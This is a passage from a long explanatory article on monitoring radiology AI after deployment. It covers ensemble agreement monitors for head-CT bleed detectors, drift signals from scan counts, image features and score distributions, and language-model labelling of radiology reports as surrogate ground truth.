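Suppose 10% of the AI's results are wrong and readers accept a third of the errors, roughly as in Milan. The rejection rate is then 6.7%. If the AI gets worse, with 13% of results wrong, while readers grow more trusting and accept half of the errors, the rejection rate falls to 6.5%. This would look like a slight improvement in the log, but the share of results that are wrong and accepted has nearly doubled, from 3.3% to 6.5%.

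An "accept" can also be weak evidence that the AI was right, because a reader who trusts the AI over their own judgement is mostly repeating its opinion. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, a 2026 study, radiology residents gave their reasons for revising assessments after seeing AI output. When they changed only their confidence and not the grade, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than themselves.

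A more useful log would record the clinician's initial decision, the AI's result and the final decision for each case. *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* recommends this, and also recommends counting both helpful corrections and changes from right to wrong. This adds a step to every scan, and somebody still has to establish which decision was right. Buttons for rejecting an output work better when mistakes are visible. A radiologist can reject an outline drawn around the wrong organ, as Mayo Clinic staff can, without searching the scan for something the AI missed.

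### Why closed products rule out most confidence estimates

An automatic confidence estimate avoids asking a busy person to judge every output. Researchers have many ways of producing one, but most of them need access to the inside of the model:

- Calibration adjusts the model's raw scores so that, among cases scored at 80%, about 80% turn out to have the disease. It requires the scores.
- Monte Carlo dropout runs the same network repeatedly with random parts switched off and measures how much the answer varies. It requires the network itself.
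- A Bayesian neural network gives each internal weight a range of possible values instead of one, so the developer has to build it that way.
- Deep ensembles train several versions of a model from different random starting points and compare their answers. They require the design and the training data.

A hospital that buys a commercial product usually gets none of this. The FDA-cleared bleed detector that the Stanford group studied returns a yes or no and the suspicious slices, and its maker discloses neither the design nor the training data. Some products show a score, but Pesapane warns that an output of 87 does not mean an 87% chance of cancer. Fang, Cheuy and colleagues argue in their 2026 policy brief, *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI*, that policymakers should consider requiring vendors to enable monitoring as a condition of deployment.

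Until that happens, hospitals have to check outputs without seeing inside the model. Cardoso and colleagues suggest checking that the image is of the right type and body part, that a measurement falls within a plausible range, and that independent models given the same image agree. If a result fails a check, the platform withholds it and sends the case to a clinician with the reason. They acknowledge that this can delay care and add work, so the handover has to fit into the existing reporting system.

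### Five models checking a sixth

Stanford's Ensembled Monitoring Model (EMM) is a detailed version of that agreement test. Fang and colleagues trained five neural networks of different sizes and layouts to detect bleeding on head CT. They trained all five on the same public collection of 18,370 scans, about 41% of which showed a bleed.

When a new scan arrives, the commercial product and the five networks analyse it in parallel. Each network gives its own yes or no without seeing the product's answer. The software then counts how many of the five match the product, which gives an agreement of 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%. Thresholds turn that percentage into one of three messages for the radiologist:

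| Networks that agree with the product | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | Increased confidence | Increased confidence |
| 3 or 4 of 5 | Similar confidence | Similar confidence |
| 1 or 2 of 5 | Decreased confidence | Similar confidence |
| 0 of 5 | Decreased confidence | Decreased confidence |

A "similar" message means that the radiologist should trust the result about as much as the product's results in general. After a "decreased" message, the radiologist might set the AI's answer aside and read the scan without it. The rule is stricter for negative results, and the radiologist gets a warning only if all five networks contradict the product. Most scans have no bleed, so a looser rule would produce many more warnings.

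Fang and colleagues tested the system on 2,919 head CTs from Stanford, 1,315 of them with a bleed. Their counts sort the product's answers as follows:

| | Product reports a bleed | Product reports no bleed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right, all five agree | 632 | 847 | 1,479 |
| Right, at least one disagrees | 151 | 697 | 848 |
| Wrong, at least one disagrees | 39 | 415 | 454 |
| Wrong, all five agree | 21 | 117 | 138 |

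The product missed 532 of the 1,315 bleeds, a sensitivity of about 60%, although its specificity was 96%. That sensitivity is well below the 84% in Geneva, but other commercial products have had similar results. *Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) reports sensitivities of 61%, 64% and 90% for three bleed detectors run on the same 3,902 scans from a Stockholm emergency hospital. A weak product leaves a monitor more errors to find, so the gains at Stanford might be smaller with a better detector.

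### Gains and false alarms

Bleeds are rarer in practice than in the test set, so Fang and colleagues resampled the scans to simulate prevalences of 30%, 15% and 5%. They assumed that a radiologist who reviews a "decreased confidence" case is always right, so the gains are a best case. A false alarm is a warning about a correct result.

The last two columns below convert the published figures, the relative gain in accuracy and the false-alarm rate, into approximate counts. The relative gain is the number of errors caught divided by the number of results that were already right, which is calculated from the product's sensitivity and specificity.

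| Product's result | Prevalence | Relative accuracy gain | False-alarm rate | Errors caught per 10,000 scans | False alarms per 10,000 scans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bleed | 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 84 | 89 |
| Bleed | 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 98 | 45 |
| Bleed | 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 113 | 14 |
| No bleed | 30% | 3.4% | 1.1% | 229 | 110 |
| No bleed | 15% | 1.4% | 1.3% | 115 | 130 |
| No bleed | 5% | 0.41% | 1.4% | 37 | 140 |

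The researchers conclude that, for positive results, the gains outweigh the false alarms at every prevalence. The 38% looks large partly because the starting point is so low. At 5% prevalence, fewer than half of the product's positive results are right, and the monitor catches about a third of the wrong ones.

For negative results, the reported benefit is clear only at 30% prevalence. The 2025 preprint is confusingly worded on this point, but the 2026 brief explicitly states that false alarms often outweigh the improvement at low prevalence. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions*, a summary of the version published in *npj Digital Medicine*, gives the same interpretation. At 5% prevalence, 98% of the product's negative results are already right, so even a monitor that rarely flags a correct result will do so far more often than it finds a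 missed bleed.

However, these verdicts compare two percentages with different denominators. The accuracy gain is relative to the results that were already right, while the false-alarm rate appears to be a share of all scans, since for positive results it falls about sixfold when prevalence does. Checking counted as a success for positive results at 30% prevalence, where it caught 84 errors and raised 89 false alarms, or about one per error. It counted as a failure for negative results at 5% prevalence, where it found 37 missed bleeds and raised 140 false alarms, or fewer than four unnecessary reviews per bleed. Many emergency physicians would accept that trade, because a missed bleed can kill and a second look takes minutes.

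The monitor compares even more favorably with checking every negative result by hand. Per 10,000 scans at 5% prevalence, the product returns about 9,350 negatives, of which about 200 are missed bleeds. Rereading all the negatives would take 46 scans for each bleed found, compared with fewer than five when rereading only the scans the monitor flags. But the monitor would fail to flag about 165 of the 200 missed bleeds.

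Radiologists read these scans anyway, which reduces the monitor's benefit. If they would have missed one in ten of the 37 bleeds without a warning, the monitor prevents about four missed bleeds per 10,000 scans, with nearly 50 reviews for each one. The true number depends on how much the AI's wrong "no bleed" makes radiologists less attentive. Fang and colleagues did not test this, since no radiologist used the monitor while reporting.

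It is also somewhat unclear which departments would benefit. Carey and Stanford Medicine both associate the 30% setting with emergency departments. In the preprint's own count of 8,935 Stanford scans, however, bleeds appeared in 34.8% of inpatient scans, 9.1% of outpatient scans and only 6.5% of emergency scans. The rate was 7.5% in the Danish emergency department and 4.5% at the Stockholm hospital, although it was 15.4% in Geneva. A typical emergency department is probably near the bottom of the table, where checking negative results takes the most effort.

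### When all five networks agree with a mistake

The most troubling test results are in the last row, the 138 scans on which the product was wrong and all five networks agreed with it. Stanford Medicine describes these as a small minority of cases, 4% of all scans, but they make up 23% of the product's 592 errors.

Most of the 138 were missed bleeds. Of the 532 bleeds that the product missed, 117 would have received the monitor's "increased confidence" message. The published gains imply that only about 100 would have received a warning, and the remaining 315 or so would have received the neutral message. A missed bleed was therefore slightly more likely to receive the monitor's strongest reassurance than its warning. Taib's readers missed more cancers when a single AI flagged nothing, and a second system that agrees with it could make this worse. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that complete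 agreement on a wrong answer could create false confidence.

Even if each network had a 50% chance of missing each of the 532 bleeds, five networks with independent errors would all miss only about 17 (one in 32). They all missed 117, because their errors cluster on the same difficult scans. These bleeds were extremely subtle, and the false alarms came from features that closely resemble blood. In a subset of 281 scans with detailed labels, bleed volume was the strongest predictor of agreement, so its confidence is highest for large bleeds, where a radiologist needs the monitor least.

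Similar training increases the overlap in blind spots. All five networks are the same broad type of image-recognition model and were trained on one dataset. Fang and colleagues do not know whether the commercial product was trained on it too. A monitor built with different methods and data might share fewer blind spots with the product, but it would still share some.

The Stockholm comparison shows that a second model can catch some of the first model's errors, but not the ones they share. One detector mistook normal structures along the brain's midline for blood 85 times, while the other two did so seven times each, so either of those could have exposed most of these false alarms. But all three sometimes flagged meningiomas, a type of tumour, as bleeds. A second model also has to be accurate enough for its disagreements to be useful. The best detector found 159 of the 176 bleeds and the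 weakest found 108, so the weakest would have contradicted the best on at least 51 real bleeds.

### A new training set for every task

The monitor's networks need thousands of labelled scans for training, and a monitor for bleeds can't check products that detect lung nodules or fractures. A hospital with 15 products would need a separate set of labelled scans for nearly every task, plus the computing power to run five more networks on each examination.

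It is uncertain how many scans are needed to train the monitor. Returns diminish at around 10,000 scans according to the preprint, but at about 4,600, roughly a quarter of the full set, according to the later brief. At 5% prevalence, small networks trained on 918 scans performed best. Fang and colleagues suspect that the larger networks had fitted too closely to a training set in which 41% of patients had a bleed. A hospital therefore cannot assume that a larger monitor will work better, and it needs to test the thresholds on its own patients. The researchers chose their thresholds partly from the product's accuracy at each level of agreement, and they do not describe confirming them on a second set of scans.

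Language models could supply the labels from existing reports, but the labels would include mistakes. The same Stanford lab has since tried to avoid using structured labels. Carey's *Model monitors radiology AI tools for potential failures* describes work presented at a radiology conference in December 2025. Camila Gonzalez and colleagues trained a general-purpose model on the hospital's own CT scans and reports. The model checks scans for findings that a commercial product has missed, and it does not need the scans' reports to do so.

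Any such monitor also needs checking. The 2026 brief reports that the bleed monitor's performance differed by gender, age and race, probably because some groups had few patients in the training data or differed from the patients it included. A hospital could therefore be checking the AI's outputs less reliably for some patients without knowing it.

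## Trend signals from scan counts, images and AI outputs

A hospital can track several figures about its imaging AI without knowing the correct answer for any scan or training a second model for every task. These figures come from the hospital's logs, the images and the AI's results. They take few resources to collect and are available within minutes of the scan. But none of them measures accuracy, so each can change for harmless reasons or stay the same while the AI gets worse.

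### Counting scans in and results out

The most basic signal is the share of eligible scans for which the AI returns a result. This share drops when an algorithm crashes or a renamed series never reaches it, as happened at the Mayo Clinic, but does not change when the AI returns a wrong result.

Even in normal operation, AI rarely returns a result for every eligible scan. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, tested Google's mammography AI on past scans from five NHS screening services. Their reading totals imply that about 7% of cases kept two human readers because the AI could not process them. A department with a similar rate that sends 200 eligible scans a day would normally get about 186 results back, and chance would rarely move that number by more than 11. If a renamed series stopped the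 AI from receiving images from a scanner that does a tenth of the work, the department would lose about 19 results, enough to notice on the first day.

The number of AI results falls every weekend, so the hospital has to divide it by the number of eligible scans. If staff include examinations that the product isn't meant to read, this share drops even when the product is working normally.

The closest published evidence for this kind of monitoring comes from radiotherapy. In *Automated linac downtime tracking across 4 radiation oncology clinics*, Serafini, Al-Hallaq and colleagues applied control charts to routine treatment and scheduling data to identify when treatment machines were out of service. The charts picked up events that staff had not reported. An AI tool that stops running could easily go unreported too, because radiologists can keep reading scans without it.

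### What the scanner records

An image's DICOM header lists details such as the patient's age and sex, the scanner model, the view and the exposure. Software can compare this month's mix of these details with that of an earlier period and raise an alarm when a new scanner, a changed protocol or an unusual group of patients appears.

Header data also help staff interpret other signals. In their retrospective data, Kelly and colleagues found that the AI flagged 10.9% of women scanned on a newer Hologic machine, compared with 6.3% on an older model from the same manufacturer. The combined rate was only about 6.6% because few of the scans came from the newer machine.

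An update to image processing can alter every image without changing the recorded fields, so a chart of those fields can miss it. The chart can also raise a false alarm when a manufacturer renames a field or a new clinic sends patients whom the AI handles well.

Even a real software change may not affect an AI's performance. *The impact of updated imaging software on the performance of machine learning*, a 2025 study of breast ultrasound, found that some models generalised adequately to images from updated software while others generalised poorly. A new version number is therefore a reason to test the AI rather than switch it off. *A guide for the deployment, validation, and accreditation of clinical digital pathology* (2026) suggests passing the same slides through the old and new set-ups and comparing the algorithm's outputs. Radiologists cannot repeat a patient's CT just for a comparison,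 but staff can sometimes process the same raw data with both software versions.

### Turning images into numbers

To detect changes that the header does not record, software has to summarise the pixels. Average brightness and contrast are easy to calculate, but in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control*, Zamzmi, Venkatesh and colleagues (2024) found that such statistics could not adequately separate chest X-rays from other kinds of medical image. They instead used neural networks to turn each image into a long list of numbers, called a feature vector. They then measured how closely each vector's direction matched that of the average vector for normal images (cosine similarity).

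The researchers, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration, simulated two months of monitoring at 100 images a day. At most 1% of the CT slices came from the wrong viewing plane in the first month, and 3% to 5% did in the second. An ordinary control chart of the daily average raised an alarm on day 34. A CUSUM chart, which accumulates small deviations, took two days from the start of the change to detect it. In a similar test with chest X-rays, CUSUM detected a rise in other image types on the first day.

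Children's X-rays were harder to distinguish from adult ones, possibly in part because teenagers' chests can look much like adults'. When Zamzmi and colleagues added children's X-rays to a stream of adult scans, the CUSUM chart caught the change quickly, but it had also raised alarms before the change began. For single images, the method recognised 85.4% of the children's X-rays and wrongly flagged 14.9% of the adult ones. On a day with four children among 100 patients, it would flag three or four scans correctly and about 14 wrongly. This makes it a poor check on each image, although the daily average can still reveal a change.

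Detection also depends heavily on the choice of network. An autoencoder, which learns to compress and rebuild images, caught only 1.4% of the wrong-plane CT slices. A network trained on labelled examples of both planes caught 98.5%, but unlike the autoencoder, it was trained to detect this specific fault. The slices were only 28 by 28 pixels, so these figures are a proof of concept and may not carry over to full-size scans.

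### The share of scans flagged

A hospital can track the share of scans an AI flags even if the product is closed, because it needs only the AI's yes-or-no result for each scan. This measure worked well when Kelly and colleagues ran the Google system at 12 screening sites in London without letting it influence care. In the first two weeks or so, the AI marked 11.3% of women for recall at one service and 12.3% at the other, well above the researchers' target. They made the threshold stricter, and the rates fell to 6.7% and 10%.

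The AI still told cancers from normal scans as well as it had in the retrospective data, with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.98 in both. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen scan with disease gets a higher score than one without, so 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. The problem was the threshold, which the researchers had set using scans from 2016, seven years earlier. The whole trial included only 73 cancers found at screening, so a fall in sensitivity would have taken far longer to establish than the excess of recalls. However, the rates varied a lot from week to week, and a smaller shift would have been much harder to spot.

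The share flagged depends on three quantities at once:

share flagged = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The Geneva bleed detector flagged 17.6% of scans. If its sensitivity fell from 84% to 74%, that share would drop to 16.1%. The share would drop by the same amount if the detector performed as before but prevalence fell from 15.4% to 13.4%, so a chart of this share alone cannot distinguish a serious fault from a month with fewer bleeds.

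In screening, the share of scans flagged is an even weaker measure of missed disease because it mostly reflects false alarms. With about eight cancers per 1,000 women, a ten-percentage-point drop in sensitivity would lower the share flagged by less than 0.1 percentage points.

### The distribution of AI scores

Some products give a score as well as a yes or no. A hospital can then compare the distribution of scores with that from an earlier period, which may reveal a change before it affects the share of scans flagged. A common method is the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which calculates the share of scans at or below each score in both periods and finds the largest gap between the two shares.

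Suppose an AI gives each scan a score from 0 to 1 and flags everything above 0.6:

| Score up to | Running total, reference period | Running total, this month | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 60% | 45% | 15 points |
| 0.4 | 75% | 70% | 5 points |
| 0.6 | 85% | 85% | 0 |
| 0.8 | 90% | 90% | 0 |
| 1.0 | 100% | 100% | 0 |

The AI flags 15% of scans in both periods, but many scans that used to score below 0.2 now score higher, and the largest gap is 0.15. (A real test uses every individual score instead of five bands.) With 100 scans in each period, chance produces a gap of up to about 0.19 in 95% of comparisons, so a gap of 0.15 would not raise an alarm. With 500 scans in each period, the limit falls to about 0.09, and the same gap would raise one.

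Venugopal, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *New Epochs in AI Supervision*, used a different measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and larger the more they differ. They ran three commercial chest X-ray products on 3,993 scans from one imaging clinic and compared each month's scores with those of the month before. Until May 2020, the divergence stayed between 0.02 and 0.18. In June, early in the COVID-19 pandemic, it rose to between 0.44 and 0.51 for all three products.

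The jump could reflect more pneumonia, worse performance or both, because the researchers, who work for the radiology AI company CARPL.ai, did not measure accuracy. They also compared the products with each other, and two that had disagreed widely before the pandemic suddenly agreed much more closely. Venugopal and colleagues suspect that one of them had always reported too much consolidation (lung filled with fluid or other material), and that the pandemic made many of those reports right. If so, closer agreement between AI products is not good evidence that either has improved.

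### From CheXstray to the first COVID-19 wave

A hospital that tracks dozens of header fields, image features and scores could end up with more charts than its staff have time to read. *CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) combined these measures into one number for a chest X-ray AI. Each day, the software compared the previous 30 days of scans with a reference year, using the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test for continuous measures, such as age, and a chi-square test, which compares observed and expected counts, for categories, such as view.

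These tests give results on different scales. The software therefore standardised each result before adding them up:

combined score = sum of weight × (result − usual average) ÷ usual standard deviation

Each weight depended on how closely that measure had followed the AI's accuracy in earlier, labelled data. A falling score meant that the new scans were becoming less like the reference scans.

Soin and colleagues then introduced faults into a year of scans from a Spanish hospital. When they added side-on images, which the AI had not been trained to read, its AUC fell from above 0.9 to about 0.85 and the combined score fell to about −4. With only side-on images left, the AUC was about 0.75 and the score about −8. In another test, they replaced the scans with ones that were difficult for the AI, and the score fell further as the cases got harder. Without the weights, the score barely separated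 the harder cases from the easier ones.

These faults were large and artificial, so the results provide little evidence about slow drift. Choosing the weights also required labelled scans that included a deliberate selection of the AI's failures, and few hospitals have such a collection for every product. One number is easier to follow than dozens, but after an alarm staff still have to look at the separate measures to find out which ones changed.

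In *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*, Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues (2024) studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at a hospital system in Mississauga, Canada. They repeatedly compared 500 recent images with 500 older ones, using both image features and the outputs of an AI that looked for 14 findings. The combined test detected the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, though with a delay, while the AI's average AUC hardly changed.

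The steady AUC is weak evidence that the AI performed well for the new patients with COVID-19. It was an average across findings, and the correct answers came from software that labelled the radiology reports and had no category for COVID-19. The drift may still have been harmless if the AI could recognise the abnormalities that COVID-19 causes.

Kore and colleagues also changed the patient mix artificially, comparing sets of 4,000 images. The combined test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but patients over 65 had to increase by 30% before it raised an alarm. The researchers could not explain the difference and warned that such monitoring may protect some groups less well than others. With 4,000 images, the test detected a 40% increase in men, but with 500 it detected none of the increases they tried. A department that takes 50 chest X-rays a day would need 80 days to collect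 4,000.

### A new scanner or more disease?

The right response to a shift in scores depends on its cause. A new scanner can raise or lower every score without affecting how well the AI ranks patients. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) tested a mammography model on three scanners from manufacturers not represented in its training data. The AUC remained similar, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted at the old threshold. On one scanner, Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance) was only 0.295.

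They mapped the new scores onto the old distribution, so that a score in the top 5% on the new scanner counts the same as one in the top 5% on the old. This raised the index to 0.651. The method required no correct answers, and 250 cases from the new scanner were enough. But it assumes that disease is as common as before. If scores rise because more women have cancer, the correction pushes the scores back down and the AI misses some of the extra cancers.

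Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024) tried to tell the two causes apart in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*. They found that AI outputs were better than image features at revealing a change in prevalence, but worse at revealing a change in the mix of mammography scanners. With 250 examinations, comparing outputs detected only 25% of the scanner shifts, while image features from any trained network detected at least 80%. Comparing outputs also detected fewer than 5% of changes in the proportion of women among chest X-ray patients.

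Their method uses this difference. Suppose 10% of the reference scans show pneumonia and an alarm sounds. The software first estimates the current prevalence from the AI's scores and gets, say, 20%. It then resamples the reference scans so that 20% of them show pneumonia, and compares the image features again:

- If the images now match, the cause was a change in prevalence.
- If they still differ, the images themselves have changed. The software then looks at the scores. If these differed before the adjustment and match after it, prevalence has changed as well.

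With 500 images, the method correctly identified prevalence shifts 85% of the time, rising to 95% with 1,000. It correctly identified scanner changes 89% of the time on average with 500 images (or 250 mammography examinations). When prevalence and scanner changed together, it was right 85% of the time with 1,000 images. The tests used real scans, but the researchers created each shift by choosing which scans to include, and real changes may be messier.

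A hospital would not need to train its own network to extract the image features, because a freely available one trained on ordinary photographs worked well. It would need a product that makes its scores available. The method cannot distinguish a new scanner from a different group of patients, since both change the images. Roschewitz and colleagues suggest adding header data to separate the two, and a hospital should already know when it has installed a new scanner.

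### Drift without harm and harm without drift

An alarm from any of these signals shows that something has changed, but not whether patients are worse off. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this difference by altering chest X-rays in 30 ways, including blur, noise, rotation and changes in brightness, and running them through two publicly available models. A test on image features raised an alarm for 97% of the alterations, compared with 52% for a test on the AI's outputs.

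They then changed the features only in ways that do not affect the output of each model's final layer. All the outputs stayed the same apart from rounding error, so the change could not have harmed anyone. The image-feature test still raised an alarm every time, and the output test never did.

That seems to favour following outputs, although the best signal depended on how harm was defined. The average predicted probability best indicated errors in the probabilities themselves, but image features were better at indicating a fall in AUC. Both models also fell below the minimum AUC of 0.75 that Badea and colleagues had set in advance, scoring 0.733 and 0.714. However, two further models with AUCs above 0.75 showed the same contrast between image and output alarms, which makes the main finding more convincing.

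Failures that move none of these signals are more dangerous. This can happen when errors cancel out. If the Geneva detector's sensitivity fell from 84% to 74% while its specificity fell from 94.5% to 92.6%, it would miss more bleeds and raise more false alarms but still flag 17.6% of scans, so the chart would stay flat. The distribution of scores might reveal the change, if the product disclosed the scores.

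Even detailed monitoring of scan counts, images and AI outputs cannot detect concept shift, where the correct interpretation of an image changes but the images themselves do not. If the software and the distribution of images stay the same, the distribution of scores must too. For example, if radiologists adopted a new guideline and started reporting smaller lung nodules, the AI would miss more of what counts as a finding, but its inputs and outputs would not change. The shift can be detected only by comparing the outputs with correct answers or surrogate labels.

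*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (Dolin, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues for testing separately for changes in the data and for a loss of performance. The performance test needs correct answers for at least some scans. A hospital can save expert time by collecting those answers only after a drift alarm, but then it won't investigate failures that cause no drift, so it still needs regular audits.

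Drift signals can also show when an audit is out of date. Suppose an AI is wrong for 8% of men and 20% of women, and staff always audit 90 men and 10 women because that was once the patient mix. The audit gives an error rate of about 9%. If the mix reverses, the true rate rises to about 19%, but the audit still gives 9%. Tracking the sex recorded in the header would show the change in mix straight away.

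| Signal | Failures it can reveal | Main source of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Share of eligible scans with a result | Crashes, routing faults, renamed series | Examinations wrongly counted as eligible |
| Scanner and protocol data | New equipment, wrong views, unsuitable patients | Renamed fields and changes that the AI handles well |
| Numerical summaries of images | Altered processing, wrong image types, unfamiliar patients | Visible changes that do not affect the AI's answer |
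| Share of scans flagged | Unsuitable thresholds, large changes in sensitivity or specificity | Changes in prevalence or case mix |
| Distribution of AI scores | Shifts in scores that may not yet affect the share flagged | Changes in prevalence or case mix |

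## Agreement with the radiologist's report as a signal

Radiologists write a report on nearly every scan, so a hospital can use these reports as rough surrogate labels for checking its imaging AI. Comparing the AI's output with the reports can reveal failures that don't show up in scan counts, image features or scores. But software can misread a report, and the radiologist who wrote it had usually seen the AI's output.

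### From report to disagreement count

Flanders, Peng and colleagues (2025) describe a working system in *A Multi-agent Large Language Model Framework to Automatically Assess Performance*. A commercial bleed detector sends a yes or no for each head CT to a database. Once a day, a script fetches the finished reports, extracts each impression (the radiologist's summary) and passes it to language models, which determine whether it describes an acute bleed. The instructions can be as short as this example, which the American College of Radiology gives for its registry: "does the radiologist report intracranial hemorrhage? Respond with positive or negative."

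Software compares the AI's result with the radiologist's report for each scan and counts the disagreements. Either one may include a finding that the other doesn't. Radiology Partners uses human review to separate the AI's errors from the radiologists', according to Radiology Business.

The two kinds of disagreement need to be counted separately, because normal scans dominate the overall agreement rate. In the hospital system that Goldsmith-Pinkham and colleagues studied, the embolism detector and the radiologists agreed on 96.7% of scans. Both reported a clot in 8.9% and neither did in 87.8%. The AI alone reported one in 1.7%, and the radiologist alone in 1.6%. If the detector broke and returned "no embolism" for every scan, it would still agree with 89.5% of the reports, but its measured sensitivity would fall from about 85% to zero.

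The hospital also has to decide what counts as agreement. For a bleed, it may be enough that the tool and the report agree on whether one is present. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared a lung nodule tool with the reports on 650 scans and found full agreement on the presence, number, size and location of nodules in only 16%. In another 32%, the tool and the report differed only in details too minor to affect the patient's care. The agreement rate is therefore 16% or 48%, depending on whether those details count.

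### Two hundred positive flags

Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues (2025), in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, applied the method to 332,809 head CTs from 37 US radiology practices. Aidoc's bleed detector had flagged 13,569 of them. Radiologists who could not see the AI's results reviewed a random 200 of the flagged scans. The researchers then judged the detector, the original reports and ChatGPT-4 Turbo's reading of those reports against the reviewers' answers.

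According to *Monitoring AI in Intracranial Haemorrhage Detection*, a summary of the study, the language model correctly classified 120 reports as positive and 79 as negative. It misclassified one report, which described the bleed outside the impression.

The detector did less well, since the reports confirmed only 60% of its flags. In *Investigators test ChatGPT-4 Turbo for radiology AI monitoring*, Carey breaks down the 80 disagreements. Seven were bleeds that the AI had found and the radiologist had missed, one was the language model's mistake, and the rest were false alarms. A monitor that treated every report as correct would have counted those seven bleeds as false alarms, giving the AI a positive predictive value of 60% instead of about 64%.

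The sample can also show where false alarms come from. The odds that a flag was false were about seven times as high on Philips scanners as on GE scanners, although 200 cases are too few to estimate that difference precisely.

However, the sample excludes the 319,240 scans that the AI did not flag, which include every bleed it missed, so the review cannot measure the detector's sensitivity. It does allow a rough estimate of specificity. If 36% of all flags were false, the AI raised false alarms on about 4,900 of some 320,000 bleed-free scans (1.5%), so its specificity was about 98.5%. A hospital that reviewed only positive flags could track false alarms quite well without noticing that the AI was missing more bleeds each month.

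The radiologists' reported sensitivity of 93.6% has the same limit. It covers only bleeds that the AI had already pointed out to them.

The language model made no errors on 79 negative reports, but its true error rate could be as high as 3.7%. At that rate, it would wrongly find a bleed in nearly 12,000 of the reports on unflagged scans, and each would look like a bleed the detector had missed. The real number is probably much lower, because a report on an ordinary normal scan is easier to read than one on a scan that confused the detector. But the 79 reports all came from flagged scans, so they cannot confirm this.

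### One detector, four scores

Flanders and colleagues included the unflagged scans. They ran nine language models on the reports of 29,766 head CTs from 14 hospitals. A different detector, from Viz.ai, had flagged 1,469 of these scans. They scored the detector against four sets of labels, each from a different choice of language models. The last column of the table below is calculated from their figures.

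| Source of the labels | Measured sensitivity | Measured positive predictive value | Accuracy | Bleeds implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 51% | 59% | 95% | about 1,700 |
| Best three models | 53% | 62% | 95% | about 1,720 |
| At least five of all nine models | 50% | 71% | 95% | about 2,090 |
| At least four of the eight open models | 46% | 74% | 94% | about 2,360 |

The detector and the scans were the same in every row. A hospital that replaced GPT-4o with the eight-model vote would see positive predictive value rise by 15 percentage points and sensitivity fall by five, and might look for a cause in the scanners. Accuracy would barely change, because most of the scans are normal.

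Two radiologists also read 1,726 of the reports and judged 236 (14%) too ambiguous or incomplete to classify. An impression of only "no change", for example, does not show whether there was a bleed to begin with. Flanders and colleagues left these reports out when they scored the language models, but a live monitor has to assign them to some category.

The 14% does not apply to reports in general, because the radiologists reviewed every case in which the eight-model vote and the detector disagreed but only a small sample of agreements. Unclear reports are more likely to produce disagreements. This selection also makes the language models look worse than they would on everyday reports. GPT-4o matched the radiologists on 78% of the clear reports, and the smallest model matched them on 51%, about as good as a coin toss. Rohren and colleagues' model was right 199 times out of 200. The difference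 probably comes partly from the choice of cases and partly from the instructions. Rohren's team had refined their instructions on more than 1,000 reports, while Flanders's often led the models to count scalp bruising as bleeding inside the skull.

Flanders and colleagues recommend a vote among several models over a single model. Their main evidence is that the nine-model vote agreed better with the detector than GPT-4o did (a correlation of 0.57 against 0.52). This is weak support, because the detector is the product under test, and labels that match it more closely are not necessarily more accurate. On the reviewed reports, the eight-model vote matched the radiologists only 65% of the time, less often than GPT-4o did. But that comparison is biased against the vote, because the researchers had picked cases in which it disagreed with the detector. Reviewing a random sample of reports would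 show which method is more accurate.

### Why rare findings are hard to score

A small labelling error can do a lot of damage when the finding is rare. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations on Evaluation*, simulated 10,000 scans with a perfect imaging AI and imperfect labels. If the language model catches every true finding but sometimes invents one, the AI's measured sensitivity is:

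measured sensitivity = prevalence ÷ [prevalence + (1 − prevalence) × (1 − label specificity)]

At 10% prevalence, labels with 90% specificity give a perfect AI a measured sensitivity of only 53%. (The paper's abstract gives a specificity of 95% for this figure, but the simulation results and the formula both give 90%.) With 95% specificity, the measured sensitivity is 69%. At that specificity, the language model correctly labels 100 of 1,000 scans as positive and wrongly labels another 45 as positive, so the AI appears to have missed those 45.

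Bleeds are rarer than that in most emergency departments. At 5% prevalence, a perfect detector would have a measured sensitivity of only 51% against labels with 95% specificity, close to what Flanders and colleagues measured. Their detector may well miss many bleeds, but we can't tell how many from the reports alone.

Measured sensitivity, unlike true sensitivity, depends on prevalence, so trends can mislead as well as single measurements. If prevalence fell from 10% to 5% while the AI and the labelling software stayed the same, measured sensitivity would drop from 69% to 51% according to the formula. To avoid mistaking such a drop for a decline in the AI's performance, a hospital can plot prevalence alongside sensitivity and check the language model's specificity on a sample of its own reports. Chavoshi and colleagues advise writing the model's instructions to avoid false positives when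 the finding is rare, even if the model then misses a few true positives.

Clearer reports would help too. *Who labels best?* (2026) describes a radiology service in which 14 hospitals share a template for reporting pulmonary embolism, so software can look for the answer in a fixed place. The researchers tested simple rules, language models and a combination of the two on 2,923 of these reports.

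### The pneumothorax audit

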